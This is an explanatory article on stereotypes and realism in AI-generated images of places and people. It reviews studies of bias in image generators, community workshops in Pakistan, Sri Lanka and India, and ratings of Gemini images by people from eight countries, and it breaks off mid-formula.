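# Stereotype correction and realism in AI-generated images of places and people

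## What image generators show by default, and what a correction can aim at

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E brought the technique to millions of users in 2022. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify sex, age, clothing or surroundings, but the picture has to show all of them. Researchers soon found that the models filled in such missing details in narrow ways, showing doctors as men, African houses as huts and Pakistani streets as dusty.

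A stereotype here is a narrow set of features, insulting or flattering, that repeatedly stands for a whole group or place. People who dislike stereotyped AI images often want different things instead. Some want an idealised depiction, which shows a place or group at its best and leaves out anything ordinary or unwelcome. Others want realism, meaning the ordinary features that residents or members would recognise, including unflattering ones. (Photorealism is the photographic quality of an image, and a photorealistic street can still be wrong in every respect its residents care about.) Still others want correct history, fair proportions of different groups, or just the picture they asked for.

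### From prompt to picture

Developers start with a very large collection of images and their captions. Stable Diffusion's came from LAION-5B, a public dataset scraped from the web. In training, the developers add random noise to the images, and the model learns to remove the noise with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software turns the prompt into numbers, draws a fresh field of random noise, and has the model clear that noise away, usually over many steps, in the direction that the prompt indicates. The result is a function of two inputs,

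image = G(ε, p),

where p is the prompt, ε the starting noise and G the trained model. The same prompt with new noise gives a different picture. Whatever the prompt leaves open, the noise and the associations that G absorbed in training must decide. Text can stay silent where a picture cannot: "the doctor administered the test" gives no hint of the doctor's sex, and a photograph of the scene almost always does.

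Stereotypes can enter through the training data. If most captioned photographs of engineers show men, a model that fits those photographs well will mostly draw men. Stereotypes can also enter through the model, if its output is more skewed than the data. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, compared training data with output for Stable Diffusion XL. They classified 88,714 faces from the training data and 10,000 images the model produced for "a photo of a person". White faces made up 63% of the training sample but 47% of the output. Men made up about half of the training sample but 65% of the output, so the gender imbalance appeared only in the output.

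Comparisons like this are easy to get wrong, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each of 62 occupations they measured how much further the output lay from an even split than the training images did:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is now the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points, which looks like a model exaggerating its data. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it surprises them. In the training data, 68% of the examples with female mechanics had a caption that stated the gender, against 30% of those with male mechanics. The test prompts stated none. Among training images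 of engineers whose captions also stated none, women made up 10%, the same as in the output. Once Seshadri and colleagues kept only captions that resembled their prompts and lacked gender words, average amplification fell to 4.35 points. Most of the apparent exaggeration came from the way people write captions. The same doubt hangs over the figures for Stable Diffusion XL, because AlDahoul and colleagues picked their training faces by looking for captions with words such as "woman" and "man".

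A third source of bias has since become more important. Developers now train scoring models (also called reward models) on people's choices between pictures. They use the scores to tune a generator, pick the best of several outputs, or search for the starting noise ε that maximizes the score of G(ε, p). In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran that search on pictures of people with prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender. With two widely used scoring models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the pictures that began with a Black subject ended with one that a classifier labelled White.

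Attractive faces also score higher. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces, half of them real photographs. Participants ranked the faces they found attractive as better images, even when comparing real photographs and even when told to judge image quality. Scoring models trained on human preferences mostly share this bias, and generators tuned to score well on them can produce an attractive face even when the prompt asks for an unattractive one. An idealised depiction may therefore appear even if no one chose it to correct a stereotype.

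### Early findings, 2022 to 2024

The studies that first described the problem tested models that have since been replaced, so their numbers are historical. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked Stable Diffusion for photos of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were broken or in bad condition. Prompts about houses gave similar contrasts, and asking for something better did not reliably help. The prompt "an African man and his fancy house" still produced a simple hut or a broken structure. These examples are two random images per prompt, so they show that the pattern occurred but not how often. Bianchi and colleagues did measure frequency for household objects. They generated 100 images of each object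 without naming a place and compared them with images made for North America, Asia and Africa. The North American set was the closest match for 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens.

In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) counted stereotypes in generated images of people of 135 nationalities. They started from an existing list of stereotypes in words and kept the 385 attributes that annotators agreed a picture could show, such as "sombrero" but not "kind". They then made 15 images for each nationality with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had annotators mark which attributes they saw, from a mixture of stereotyped and randomly chosen ones. The stereotyped attributes were on average three times as likely to appear as the random ones, and 27 times as likely in images of Nigerians.

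A second test included prompts that contradicted the stereotype. Images of "a Bangladeshi person" closely resembled those of both a poor Bangladeshi person and a rich one, so the word "rich" had changed little. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were more similar to the stereotyped images than to the non-stereotyped ones. The annotators identified with various nationalities but all lived in the United States, and the method can only find stereotypes that are already on the list. Some of those stereotypes were compliments, such as the elegance that appeared in images of French people.

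In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked people who knew the places well what was wrong with the pictures, which neither of the other teams did. They held focus groups with 36 people who had lived in or studied Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Participants suggested prompts and then reviewed the resulting images. For "People spending their day in Peshawar", one Pakistani participant got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws" and said it lacked markets, old frescoes, woodwork from before independence and cultural stalls. An Indian participant said that pictures of daily life in Mumbai reduced the city to congestion and poverty. Others said the images left out the upscale shops of Pakistani cities. Several recognised exoticism, which makes a culture look colourful, ancient or strange at the expense of its ordinary present.

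Peshawar does have dusty streets and rickshaws. The problem was the picture's connotation, what it suggests beyond the objects it shows, and the absence of everything else. The participant's list of missing things is also ambiguous, because markets and stalls are ordinary features of a city, while frescoes and carved woodwork are closer to what appears on its postcards. This ambiguity came up again in 2025, in workshops in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India.

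### Whether stereotyped pictures change beliefs

Part of the case for correction is that stereotyped images affect the people who see them. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Online images amplify gender bias* (*Nature*), using Google searches and no AI images. They recruited a nationally representative US sample of 450 people, of whom 423 finished. Participants in one group each searched Google Images for 22 occupations from a pool of 54 and uploaded a picture for each. A second group did the same with Google News but uploaded text. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

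The researchers measured the strength of the association, ignoring its direction. On average, it was 0.06 higher in the image group than in either the text group or the control group, which did not differ from each other. That shift is small, but ratings for some occupations shifted much more. The rating for "model" was −0.32 after reading and −0.62 after looking at pictures. The researchers also gave a test of implicit bias, which times how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored higher than the control group, and still did three days later, but its lead over the text group immediately after the task was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues treat the implicit result as only suggestive.

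A stronger association is not necessarily less accurate. Someone who comes away thinking that nurses are mostly women, for example, has learned something true. But a separate comparison in the same work, covering 685 occupations, showed that Google Images did overstate the share of men. Its average was 0.15 on the male side of the scale, compared with 0.08 in US labour figures.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which 100 participants chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then saw Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. White men made up 85% of the model's output for that prompt. Afterwards, participants chose White men 38.20% of the time, up from 32.36%. A control group that looked at fractals showed no such rise.

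AlDahoul and colleagues showed people six images and then asked them to estimate, for example, what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Images of six bearded men raised the estimates above those of people who had seen no images, and images of six men with varied facial hair lowered them. The effect was the same whether participants believed the images came from an AI or from an artist.

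In another test, AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants what percentage of American chefs are White after showing them a corrective set of six chefs from six racial groups. Such a set will tend to lower estimates whether or not they were too high to begin with. The researchers count the change as a reduction in bias, but by the standard of American labour statistics, the new estimates could equally be too low. Corrected images influence viewers too, so the choice of what to correct towards also affects what viewers believe.

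### Six things an image can match

Suppose a user asks for "a doctor outside a clinic in Lahore". A developer, a critic or a resident might want the picture to match any of at least six things.

| What the image should match | What that asks of this prompt | What would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A particular fact | If the user names a real doctor, that person. If not, only fixed details, such as the script on the signboard | Records and photographs |
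| Population statistics | Women and men in the same proportions as among Lahore's doctors | A count of a stated population |
| Equal shares | As many women as men, whatever the count says | A decision about which groups to balance |
| Ordinary local features (realism) | The clinic, clothes and street that a resident would recognise, clutter included | Recognition by residents |
| Preferred representation | The clinic and doctor that the community would like others to see | The community's wishes |
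| The user's request | A spotless clinic or a derelict one, as the user asked | The user |

Only some parts of an image can be checked against facts. The South Asian participants judged accuracy where a subject has a fixed form, such as a named mosque, or a fixed element, such as the right equipment for cricket. They did not look for one correct picture of something as open as "a South Asian family". Some images did get facts wrong. For example, prompts about Bangladesh produced Hindi writing where there should have been Bengali. A signboard in Lahore can also be in the wrong language, but an image can't get the sex of an unnamed doctor wrong, because no fact determines it.

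Matching images to statistics requires choosing a population, and the prompt may not specify one. Bianchi and colleagues used US labour figures because the training dataset was built in the United States. They found that 99% of the software developers Stable Diffusion depicted were White, compared with 56% in the US figures. Those figures would be the wrong comparison for a user in Lahore. Some people also don't want images to reproduce real proportions. If 30% of Lahore's doctors were women, 100 pictures matching that share would show 30 women and would perpetuate whatever had kept the share at 30%. Showing 50 women would make the shares equal but would misinform anyone who took the pictures as evidence about Lahore.

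Equal shares also depend on a list of groups. AlDahoul and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL twelve times, once for each combination of two genders and six racial groups: Black, White, Asian, Indian, Latinx and Middle Eastern. Their software then picked one of the twelve versions at random for each image. The results for "a photo of a person" were nearly even, and the same method can produce other proportions. But none of the groups is Pakistani, and if the method used even proportions for images of doctors in Lahore, one doctor in six would be White. This is over-diversification, which means adding variation where the prompt already determines what should appear.

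Realism and preferred representation often agree. A participant from Pakistan noticed that nobody in pictures of a political protest wore Western clothes, which are common among men in Pakistan. Adding them would make the pictures both more realistic and more welcome. The two goals conflict over things that residents know well but would rather not show, such as cracked pavement outside a clinic.

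Members of the same community also raise different concerns. Participants from an oppressed caste described at length how images of Dalits, the lowest group in the Indian caste hierarchy, showed dirt and hardship without songs, dance or celebrations. Other participants did not mention this. Qadri and colleagues add that their groups, recruited in English and partly through universities, may largely reflect the urban upper class. The portrayal such a group prefers could leave out most of a city.

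The user's request can conflict with all the other aims. A film-maker may need the derelict clinic that residents are tired of seeing, and an illustrator may want a doctor who is neither young nor handsome. The fancy house that came out as a hut and the unattractive face that came out attractive both failed to match the request, though the first looked worse than requested and the second looked better. Efforts to remove stereotypes can also interfere with the request. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), which covers images from three commercial systems, reports that refining prompts can reduce stereotypes but make the pictures less relevant and less suited to their context. This drawback is harder to notice when software rewrites the prompt before the model receives it.

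The debate over ideal and ordinary images long predates image generators. Stuart Hall, the British cultural theorist whose phrase "regime of representation" Qadri and colleagues took for their title, discussed it in his 1997 essay *The Spectacle of the "Other"*. One strategy he examined was countering negative images of Black people with positive ones. He agreed that this widens the range of what people see, but cautioned that the new images do not necessarily displace the old ones and that the opposition between good and bad versions of the group remains. Similarly, countering an image of a dusty street in Lahore with one of a gleaming hospital still frames the city in terms of whether it is poor.

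Ella Shohat and Robert Stam argued in *Unthinking Eurocentrism* (1994) that realism is a difficult standard to apply, because critics who only hunt for errors assume a single truth about a community against which they can check each picture. They did not consider every portrayal equally valid, since communities have a real stake in partial truths about themselves. They also noticed that viewers tend to take one image of a marginalised group as representing the whole group, but one image of a dominant group as a single case among many.

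### One image and a set of images

Pakistani participants said that veils and headscarves were not a problem in themselves, especially in a picture of a religious festival. They objected because the veils were in every picture. A critic should therefore look at the whole series, since the fault is not in any single image and changing one image would not fix it.

Only a set of images can match population statistics or show groups in equal shares, since a picture of one doctor shows one person. Small sets can mislead. A generator with even odds will produce four doctors of the same sex one time in eight. One that draws men nine times in ten, about the rate AlDahoul and colleagues found for doctors in 10,000 images, will produce four men roughly two times in three. A screenshot of four male doctors could come from either generator. Results also depend on the generator. *The Digital Mirror* (2025)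 cites a sample of 99 images from nine generators in which the great majority of doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists were men, with significant variation between the models.

Researchers can measure sameness without counting groups. AlDahoul and colleagues made 1,000 faces for each racial group, turned each face into a list of numbers, and calculated how closely it matched the others in its group. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, although any one of the bearded men could have been a believable portrait. White faces were the most varied. After the researchers tuned the model on a more diverse collection of photographs, the average similarity for Middle Eastern faces fell to 0.41.

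Factual errors, by contrast, can be judged in a single picture. If one picture of Lahore in a hundred has a signboard in the wrong script, that picture is wrong, however accurate the other ninety-nine are. Whether a picture follows the user's request is also judged one picture at a time. A developer can look at ten thousand pictures of doctors and adjust the proportions, but a user usually keeps only one and can't tell from it whether the result is chance or the generator's default.

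## Workshops in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India: clean cityscapes or electricity poles

The South Asian focus groups of 2023 mostly produced complaints about AI-generated images. Rida Qadri, who had led them, then studied what people wanted from such images and how they reached their judgments. For *The Case for 'Thick Evaluations' of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India. Participants in Pakistan argued about whether images of their cities should include the electricity poles. All four researchers worked at Google, which makes image generators.

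### How the workshops ran

Local partners recruited participants through institutions and their own contacts, looking for people who differed in ways that mattered locally. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. The team selected 15 people per country, and 11 took part in Pakistan, 11 in Sri Lanka and 15 in India.

Participants first wrote their own prompts, each combining an identity with a local landmark or event, such as "a group of Punjabi women in front of Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore". A researcher generated the images and gave each person a private collection to comment on. The researchers asked whether each image was a good representation of the person's culture, and left "good" and "representation" undefined so that participants could define them.

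Each workshop lasted about four hours. Those in Pakistan and Sri Lanka met in person, and two groups in India met over video. Participants discussed what they wanted from images, tried to get better ones by revising their prompts with a model, and compared results. In the earlier task, everyone had written down an opinion before hearing anyone else's. The researchers transcribed the recordings and sorted the remarks into themes. They published no counts, so the workshops show which views people held and how they defended them, but not how common any view was.

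### The argument in Pakistan

The published quotations identify speakers only by country and number. PK-4, a man from Punjab, asked the others whether they wanted AI pictures to "wash away our sins", have no electricity poles and be "very clean". He said he did not want positive pictures all the time because that would not be accurate.

A picture of a Lahore street without electricity poles may be accurate, but if no picture ever shows poles, the pictures together misrepresent the city. PK-4's objection therefore applies to a developer whose model makes every Pakistani street tidy by default, but hardly to a user who wants a picture of one tidy street.

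PK-1, a woman from Punjab, thought the choice between clean cityscapes and electricity poles depended on who was asking. Officials and ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, "whitewashed" ones, "but we want to have stray cats and [electricity] poles". For people who live on a street, cats and poles are part of how it looks and not a criticism of the country, but an ambassador has to think about foreigners who may never see it.

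Her division between officials and residents is too simple, though. PK-11, a man under 25 from South Punjab, complained that one image looked like "Pakistan from the 70s" and that the country had "a Western touch now". He wanted a picture that was both more flattering and more realistic, since he thought the image was out of date. When PK-1 said "we", the word covered at most some of the people in the room.

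PK-2, from Gilgit-Baltistan in the north, said that asking for images that are "too real" restricts what the AI can do artistically. Qadri and colleagues introduce this as agreement with PK-4, but it reads more like a warning against requiring electricity poles in every image. The warning is fair if every image has to be realistic, because someone might ask for Lahore as a watercolour fairy tale. It is much weaker if realism is only the default for prompts that don't specify the style or condition of the street.

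The same tension came up over clothes. Some participants felt that showing Pakistani women only in traditional dress, never in Western clothes, would suggest that Pakistan was not modern. Others answered that the pictures reflected some women and should stay. PK-7, a woman under 25 from Punjab, said images had to represent the culture "as opposed to a small minority of women". PK-11 replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one of the four could be of "a woman from a modern society".

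On another occasion, PK-7 said that women around her do wear Western clothes, but that one would see traditional clothes in a bazaar, so she didn't expect a crop top in the picture, "even though that is very me". A developer who assumed that people want to see themselves in images would have misjudged her opinion.

Both accepted that some Pakistani women wear Western clothes, and PK-11 did not contest that these women are a minority. They disagreed about whether a handful of pictures should show what Pakistani women usually wear or the range of what they wear.

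### Five ways an image can go wrong

Qadri and colleagues sorted the participants' judgements, across all three countries, into five dimensions: incorrectness, missingness, specificity, coherence and connotation.

*Incorrectness* applies when an image is meant to show one specific real thing. For example, participants could not get the model to properly draw the Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in Sri Lanka.

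*Missingness* is the absence of things that people expect of a place. LK-5 noticed that the Sri Lankan images never included post offices, railway stations, local food or beaches, which was odd for an island, though no single image has to contain a beach. LK-11 found the national bird and two trees, the Naa and the Bo, missing. These requests differ because people in Sri Lanka use post offices and railway stations, while a national bird is an emblem. Putting the bird in every picture would make the pictures easier to recognise as Sri Lankan but no more realistic.

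*Specificity* means that details belong to the group in the prompt, rather than to a neighbouring group or a national average. IN-3, a participant from Assam in India's north-east, explained that saris vary by region and that the ones she was shown looked northern, or "mainstream". PK-8 saw Arab influence in the long dresses and hijabs of a scene meant to be Pakistani.

*Coherence* means that the things in an image belong together. LK-10 looked at a picture of the Sinhalese new year and found Tamil clothes, lanterns that seemed Chinese and no symbol of the festival. Behaviour can be incoherent too. One image showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody does that. In another, women at a press club wore jewellery as if for a picnic, though according to PK-8 women go there to protest. An image can also mix time periods. IN-5 said that women in Punjab no longer cover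 their heads, even in villages, although her mother and grandmother had. A survey could test this sweeping claim, since people who know a place well can still be wrong about how common something is there.

*Connotation* is what the image suggests. PK-11 objected that every man in the Pakistani pictures had a beard, and pointed to a man in the workshop who had none. Participants said the beards evoked Western stereotypes about Pakistanis. In India, some participants associated women in saris with a traditional idea of Indian women that they did not want to see repeated.

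An image can get every object right and still have an unwanted connotation, as the dusty street in Peshawar did. For example, a picture might show a woman in a shalwar kameez, a long tunic over loose trousers, buying vegetables in a Lahore bazaar. Correcting the clothes or the stall wouldn't help, because both are accurate, and women do dress this way in the bazaar, as PK-7 said. A viewer who has seen a hundred such pictures and never one of a Pakistani woman in an office may still conclude that the country is behind the times.

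A picture's connotation depends on the other pictures a viewer has seen and, for the participants, on what they believe foreigners think of them. PK-11 said of a series of pictures without women, "I don't know what they think of us." He was judging the imagined viewer as well as the pictures. The same bazaar scene might suggest only shopping to a viewer in Lahore and backwardness to one in London, so no connotation score can be valid for every audience.

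### Thin and thick evaluation

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished thin from thick description, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz retold his example in *Thick Description* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one from a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A third boy mocks the signal by imitating it badly, and may practise the imitation at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. The thin description is that a boy contracts his eyelid. The thick description says what he is doing, for whom and under what shared code, so an observer must know the code to give it.

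Qadri and colleagues apply this distinction to tests of image generators. A thin evaluation assesses what is observable in the picture. A researcher might calculate how closely it resembles reference photographs, count skin tones, or have anonymous annotators score it on a fixed scale. In a thick evaluation, people who know the place interpret the image, using their own categories and talking with each other. Qadri and colleagues would keep thin evaluation, which works very well for the Lotus Tower, but they object when developers use it to assess qualities such as coherence and connotation.

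IN-15, a woman from Kashmir, said that including Muslim women counts as diversity elsewhere in India or in the West. Muslims are the majority in Kashmir, so she also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim. A test that counted hijabs as evidence of diversity would give a high score to pictures she found monotonous.

The distinction between thin and thick methods is less sharp than the terms suggest. Anyone can count the beards in a set of pictures, and a survey could establish how many Pakistani men have one, but the participants were needed to identify beards as something that mattered. Qadri and colleagues hypothesize that some dimensions suit thin methods and others suit thick ones, and say this still needs to be tested.

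Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words. When asked to explain why an image was wrong, participants sometimes could say only that "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried to write such knowledge down for single objects. They ran hour-long online workshops with 27 people: blind and low-vision people in Britain, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. From the discussions they made a yes/no checklist for each of six objects, including a guide cane, a Kerala racing boat and a South Indian drum. An image passed only if it met every criterion.

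When a researcher applied the checklists by hand, the results matched the majority of participants on more than 80% of the workshop images, though the team had built the checklists from those same images. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed with the researchers on 78% to 88% of new images, depending on the object. Those figures overstate its ability, because a judge that rejected every image would also have done well on objects that the generators nearly always got wrong. None of the 50 racing boats passed the check by hand, but GPT-4o approved 17%. It was good at checking whether a cane was white but poor at checking the shape of a boat's stern. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably do better.

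A better judge would not resolve disagreement among participants. Participants disagreed with each other about 33% of the workshop images, and Johnson and colleagues left highly contested criteria out of the checklists, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this risks reproducing dominant views. Applied to the Pakistani workshop, the same procedure would probably have kept a criterion about the script on shop signs and dropped everything the participants had argued about, including the electricity poles and the Western clothes.

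### One image in four

PK-11's proposal to show a woman from a modern setting in one of the four pictures is a sensible compromise for two people arguing over such a small set. It concedes a good deal to PK-7, because the other three women would still wear traditional clothes. It also removes the sameness that PK-11 complained about, without anyone having to decide which woman is the real Pakistani.

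It does not explain why the share should be a quarter. If the pictures are supposed to reflect Pakistan, somebody has to count, and the count will depend on the setting. PK-7's bazaar would give one figure and a university campus another. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built software that makes the user state a target before it generates anything. The target can be equal shares, statistics for a country or the world that a language model looks up, or the user's own numbers. The software then writes prompts for the different groups in those proportions. Where it can compare like with like, it measures how far the images miss the target as

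E = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the target share of group i and pᵢ its share among the images. Nizam and Davis used this for skin tones, but the arithmetic works for any groups.

If, for illustration, 10% of women in some setting wear Western clothes, a set of four with one such woman has shares of 25% and 75% against targets of 10% and 90%, so E = 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. With none, E = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Lower is better, so the set that PK-11 complained about scores better than the one he proposed. The share in a set of four can't fall between zero and 25%, and 10% is closer to zero. For the same reason, the best-scoring set of four would leave out any group that makes up less than an eighth of the population.

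PK-11's quarter makes more sense as a guaranteed minimum that gives a minority a place whatever its size. This aim is defensible, but it differs from statistical accuracy, and other minorities could claim a place on the same grounds. A Hindu woman in Sindh or a Balti speaker from the mountains has as good a case as a woman in jeans, and there are only four places.

The proposal also leaves open who decides. Nizam and Davis leave the decision to the user and accept that people may reasonably disagree about the right target. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) compare a generator's output with a reference population, and they call choosing that population a main challenge of their method. A user in Toronto who types "a Pakistani woman" may have no opinion about the right share of Western clothes, while PK-7 and PK-11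 do have opinions but aren't writing the prompt.

Images can show the correct share of each trait and still create a new stereotype through how the traits are combined. Jung and colleagues look for the largest gap between the images and the reference population across many groups at once, including combinations of traits. Suppose a quarter of the women should wear Western clothes, and half should appear in offices and half in bazaars, with no connection between clothes and setting. A generator could match these figures while placing every woman in Western clothes in an office. They would then make up 25% of the pictures, twice the intended 12.5%, and none would appear in a bazaar. Counting clothes alone would not reveal the problem. Four pictures also can't show every combination, since two kinds of clothing, two settings and two age groups already make eight.

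The word "modern" is also a problem. If the woman in Western clothes represents modern society, the other three presumably represent something else, and a surgeon in a shalwar kameez fits neither description. The compromise adds variety but keeps the assumption that made the original pictures unwelcome, namely that traditional clothes mean a backward country.

The proposal doesn't work when the user sees only one image. A generator that always draws the most common kind of woman will never draw the less common one. If it draws the less common one at random a quarter of the time, the share will be right across all its users, but three out of four of them will still see only the picture that PK-11 objected to. Random choice is unreliable even for sets of four, because with independent draws all four women would wear traditional clothes 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of the time. To guarantee the quarter,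 a developer has to plan the four pictures together. Even then, a magazine editor who receives the set will print one picture, and readers won't see the others.

Asking the user is one alternative. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, a 2025 opinion piece by Qadri, Madaio and Mary Gray in Communications of the ACM, describes a hypothetical system that responds to a question about saris by asking which kinds the user means. An image generator could also ask where the Pakistani woman is and what she is doing. This would help PK-7, who knows what people wear in which places. But a user who knows nothing about Pakistan might well answer from the stereotype.

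### The case for group discussion, and its costs

Qadri and colleagues conclude that developers should have people discuss images together, in addition to collecting separate ratings. Their best evidence is a conversation about Nauroz, a holiday that some Pakistanis celebrate. Participant PK-10 described ten days of festivities in Skardu, including contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. PK-6, from Gilgit, knew it as a time for music and sports. PK-7 had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. If the three had separately rated a picture of Nauroz in Pakistan, PK-7's score would have counted as much as the others', and the average would have mixed PK-7's lack of knowledge with the others' judgement.

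Discussion can fill such gaps. It can also reveal disagreements that don't come from a gap, as with PK-7 and PK-11, who knew the same facts but wanted different pictures. Qadri and colleagues call this second kind of disagreement ontological, because it concerns what an image represents and what it ought to represent. An average hides the difference between the two kinds. LK-11 made a more practical argument for discussion, that five people looking at one image would each point out different elements, and next time all of them would have "a more keen eye". Fixed scales, by contrast, limit people to categories researchers chose in advance. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, which Qadri co-wrote, extends the argument to the labelling of training data and adds that the outcome depends on who takes part in the discussion and who funds it.

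The evidence that discussion improves judgements is weaker than the argument for it. Qadri and colleagues write that talking shifted people's understanding and resolved some disagreements, but they don't report how many participants changed their minds, although the comments written beforehand could have served as a baseline. They also don't report whether PK-7 accepted PK-11's proposal in the dispute about clothes. And people in a group may give way to whoever is most confident.

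The workshops took roughly 150 hours of participants' time, plus recruiting, transcription, translation and analysis. Cost is therefore an obvious objection to running more of them, but payments to participants are unlikely to stop a large company. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees, less than £5, in India. Four-hour workshops with twelve people from each of the 135 nationalities that Jha and colleagues covered would take 6,480 hours of participants' time, which a company that trains image models could afford.

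One workshop per nationality would not be enough. Skardu and Gilgit, for example, are in the same region of Pakistan but celebrate Nauroz differently. Johnson and colleagues say that a developer would have to consider thousands of communities, and that neither their own method nor comparable qualitative studies can feasibly cover them. Researchers who include many places end up with very few people from each. *Back to the Communities* (2025) drew on workshops with 59 people from 19 countries, about three per country. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes another option, in which one designated representative consults the community and then rates the images. The results also become outdated as cultures change. If IN-5 is right, an accurate image of her village would show headscarves differently now than in her grandmother's time.

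The small samples limit what anyone can conclude. Of the 37 participants, 30 were under 35 and 31 had an undergraduate or postgraduate education. All 11 Pakistanis came from Punjab or the Gilgit-Baltistan region, so none came from Karachi, Peshawar or Quetta. The recruiters chose people for their variety, which helps identify the kinds of objection that exist but is a poor way to measure how many people share them. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their findings hold elsewhere. They also leave the question of how developers should use the results to future research.

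More capable generators will make some of the findings obsolete; a newer model may draw the Lotus Tower without difficulty. But it will still have to show a street in Lahore with or without electricity poles, and its developer can learn from the workshop only why PK-1 wanted them there. Finding out whether most people in Lahore agree with her would require showing the same pictures to a much larger group.

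## Ratings by people from the countries shown, and the problem of flattering stereotypes

A developer who wants to compare two versions of a generator needs scores as well as conversations. *Back to the Communities* (October 2025), a study by researchers at three British universities, began as a plan for a checklist that could score any generator on any culture. In preparatory workshops, experts in cultural studies warned the researchers that no such universal test could work. The team then had people from eight countries rate pictures of their own country and discuss them afterwards.

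### Rating 312 Gemini images

The countries were Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Team members rated the images of their home country and recruited 16 outside evaluators, about two per country, who were easy for them to reach. All the images came from Google's Gemini app. The team wrote 13 English prompts with a blank for the country or city, covering subjects such as a family, a breakfast, a school and a birthday party. Three images per prompt made 39 images per country and 312 in all.

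The evaluators first wrote down who they were and what each picture should and should not include. They then rated every image in seven ways. On five-point scales, they rated how well it answered the prompt, reflected real life and made sense as a whole. They answered yes or no to whether it contained stereotypes and whether it had demeaning connotations. On two more scales, they rated their satisfaction and emotional reaction.

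Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images, and demeaning connotations in about half of those. Birthday parties had the worst ratings of any subject. The Irish ones showed leprechaun hats, shamrocks and flags, and one evaluator thought Gemini had understood the request as "an Irish-themed birthday party". Breakfasts did much better, and evaluators judged 15% of them demeaning. This is probably because breakfast food differs between countries, so the food itself can identify the country. A birthday party in Dublin looks much like one in Zurich, so Gemini probably used hats and flags to show that the party was Irish.

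The breakfast images were still often wrong. The Nigerian group said none of their breakfast images met expectations, and one evaluator added that none showed a typical breakfast of the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups. Yet across all image subjects, the Nigerian evaluators called only 3% of their images demeaning.

### Kampala and Switzerland

Ugandan participants judged 60% of their images demeaning, the highest share of any group. The images showed only the countryside and poor people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator said a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". Another said Uganda was known as the Pearl of Africa and that nobody who saw these images would want to visit.

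The two evaluators wanted different things. An image of an ordinary brick house would address the first complaint, which is about realism, but it might not address the second, because tourists don't travel to see ordinary brick houses.

Switzerland already has the kind of picture that the second evaluator wanted. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every one of its images and demeaning connotations in none. They explained that the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland, which the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) describes the same Switzerland of chalets and fondue, and a Finland of snow and pines, in prompts that language models had rewritten.)

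The two yes/no questions therefore measure different things. An image is stereotyped when it draws on a narrow set of features, so a picture of a chalet can be as stereotyped as one of a hut. Whether it is also demeaning depends on what it implies about the people's worth or standing, and on who is looking. Irish evaluators noticed that many of the pictures of Irish families contained alcohol, and one complained that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink". But the group also laughed about it and gave the family pictures fairly positive emotional ratings. Irish people living abroad minded the Guinness more than those living in Ireland did.

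An image can also be flattering and wrong. One image of a "person in Switzerland" showed someone in lederhosen from Bavaria, in southern Germany. The only German-speaking Swiss evaluator gave it the lowest score for coherence, while the two French speakers gave it 5 and 4 out of 5. The researchers suggest that the French speakers were less familiar with German-speaking cultures. Without the German speaker, the group would have rated the image as coherent.

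### What groups of three can show

The researchers measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

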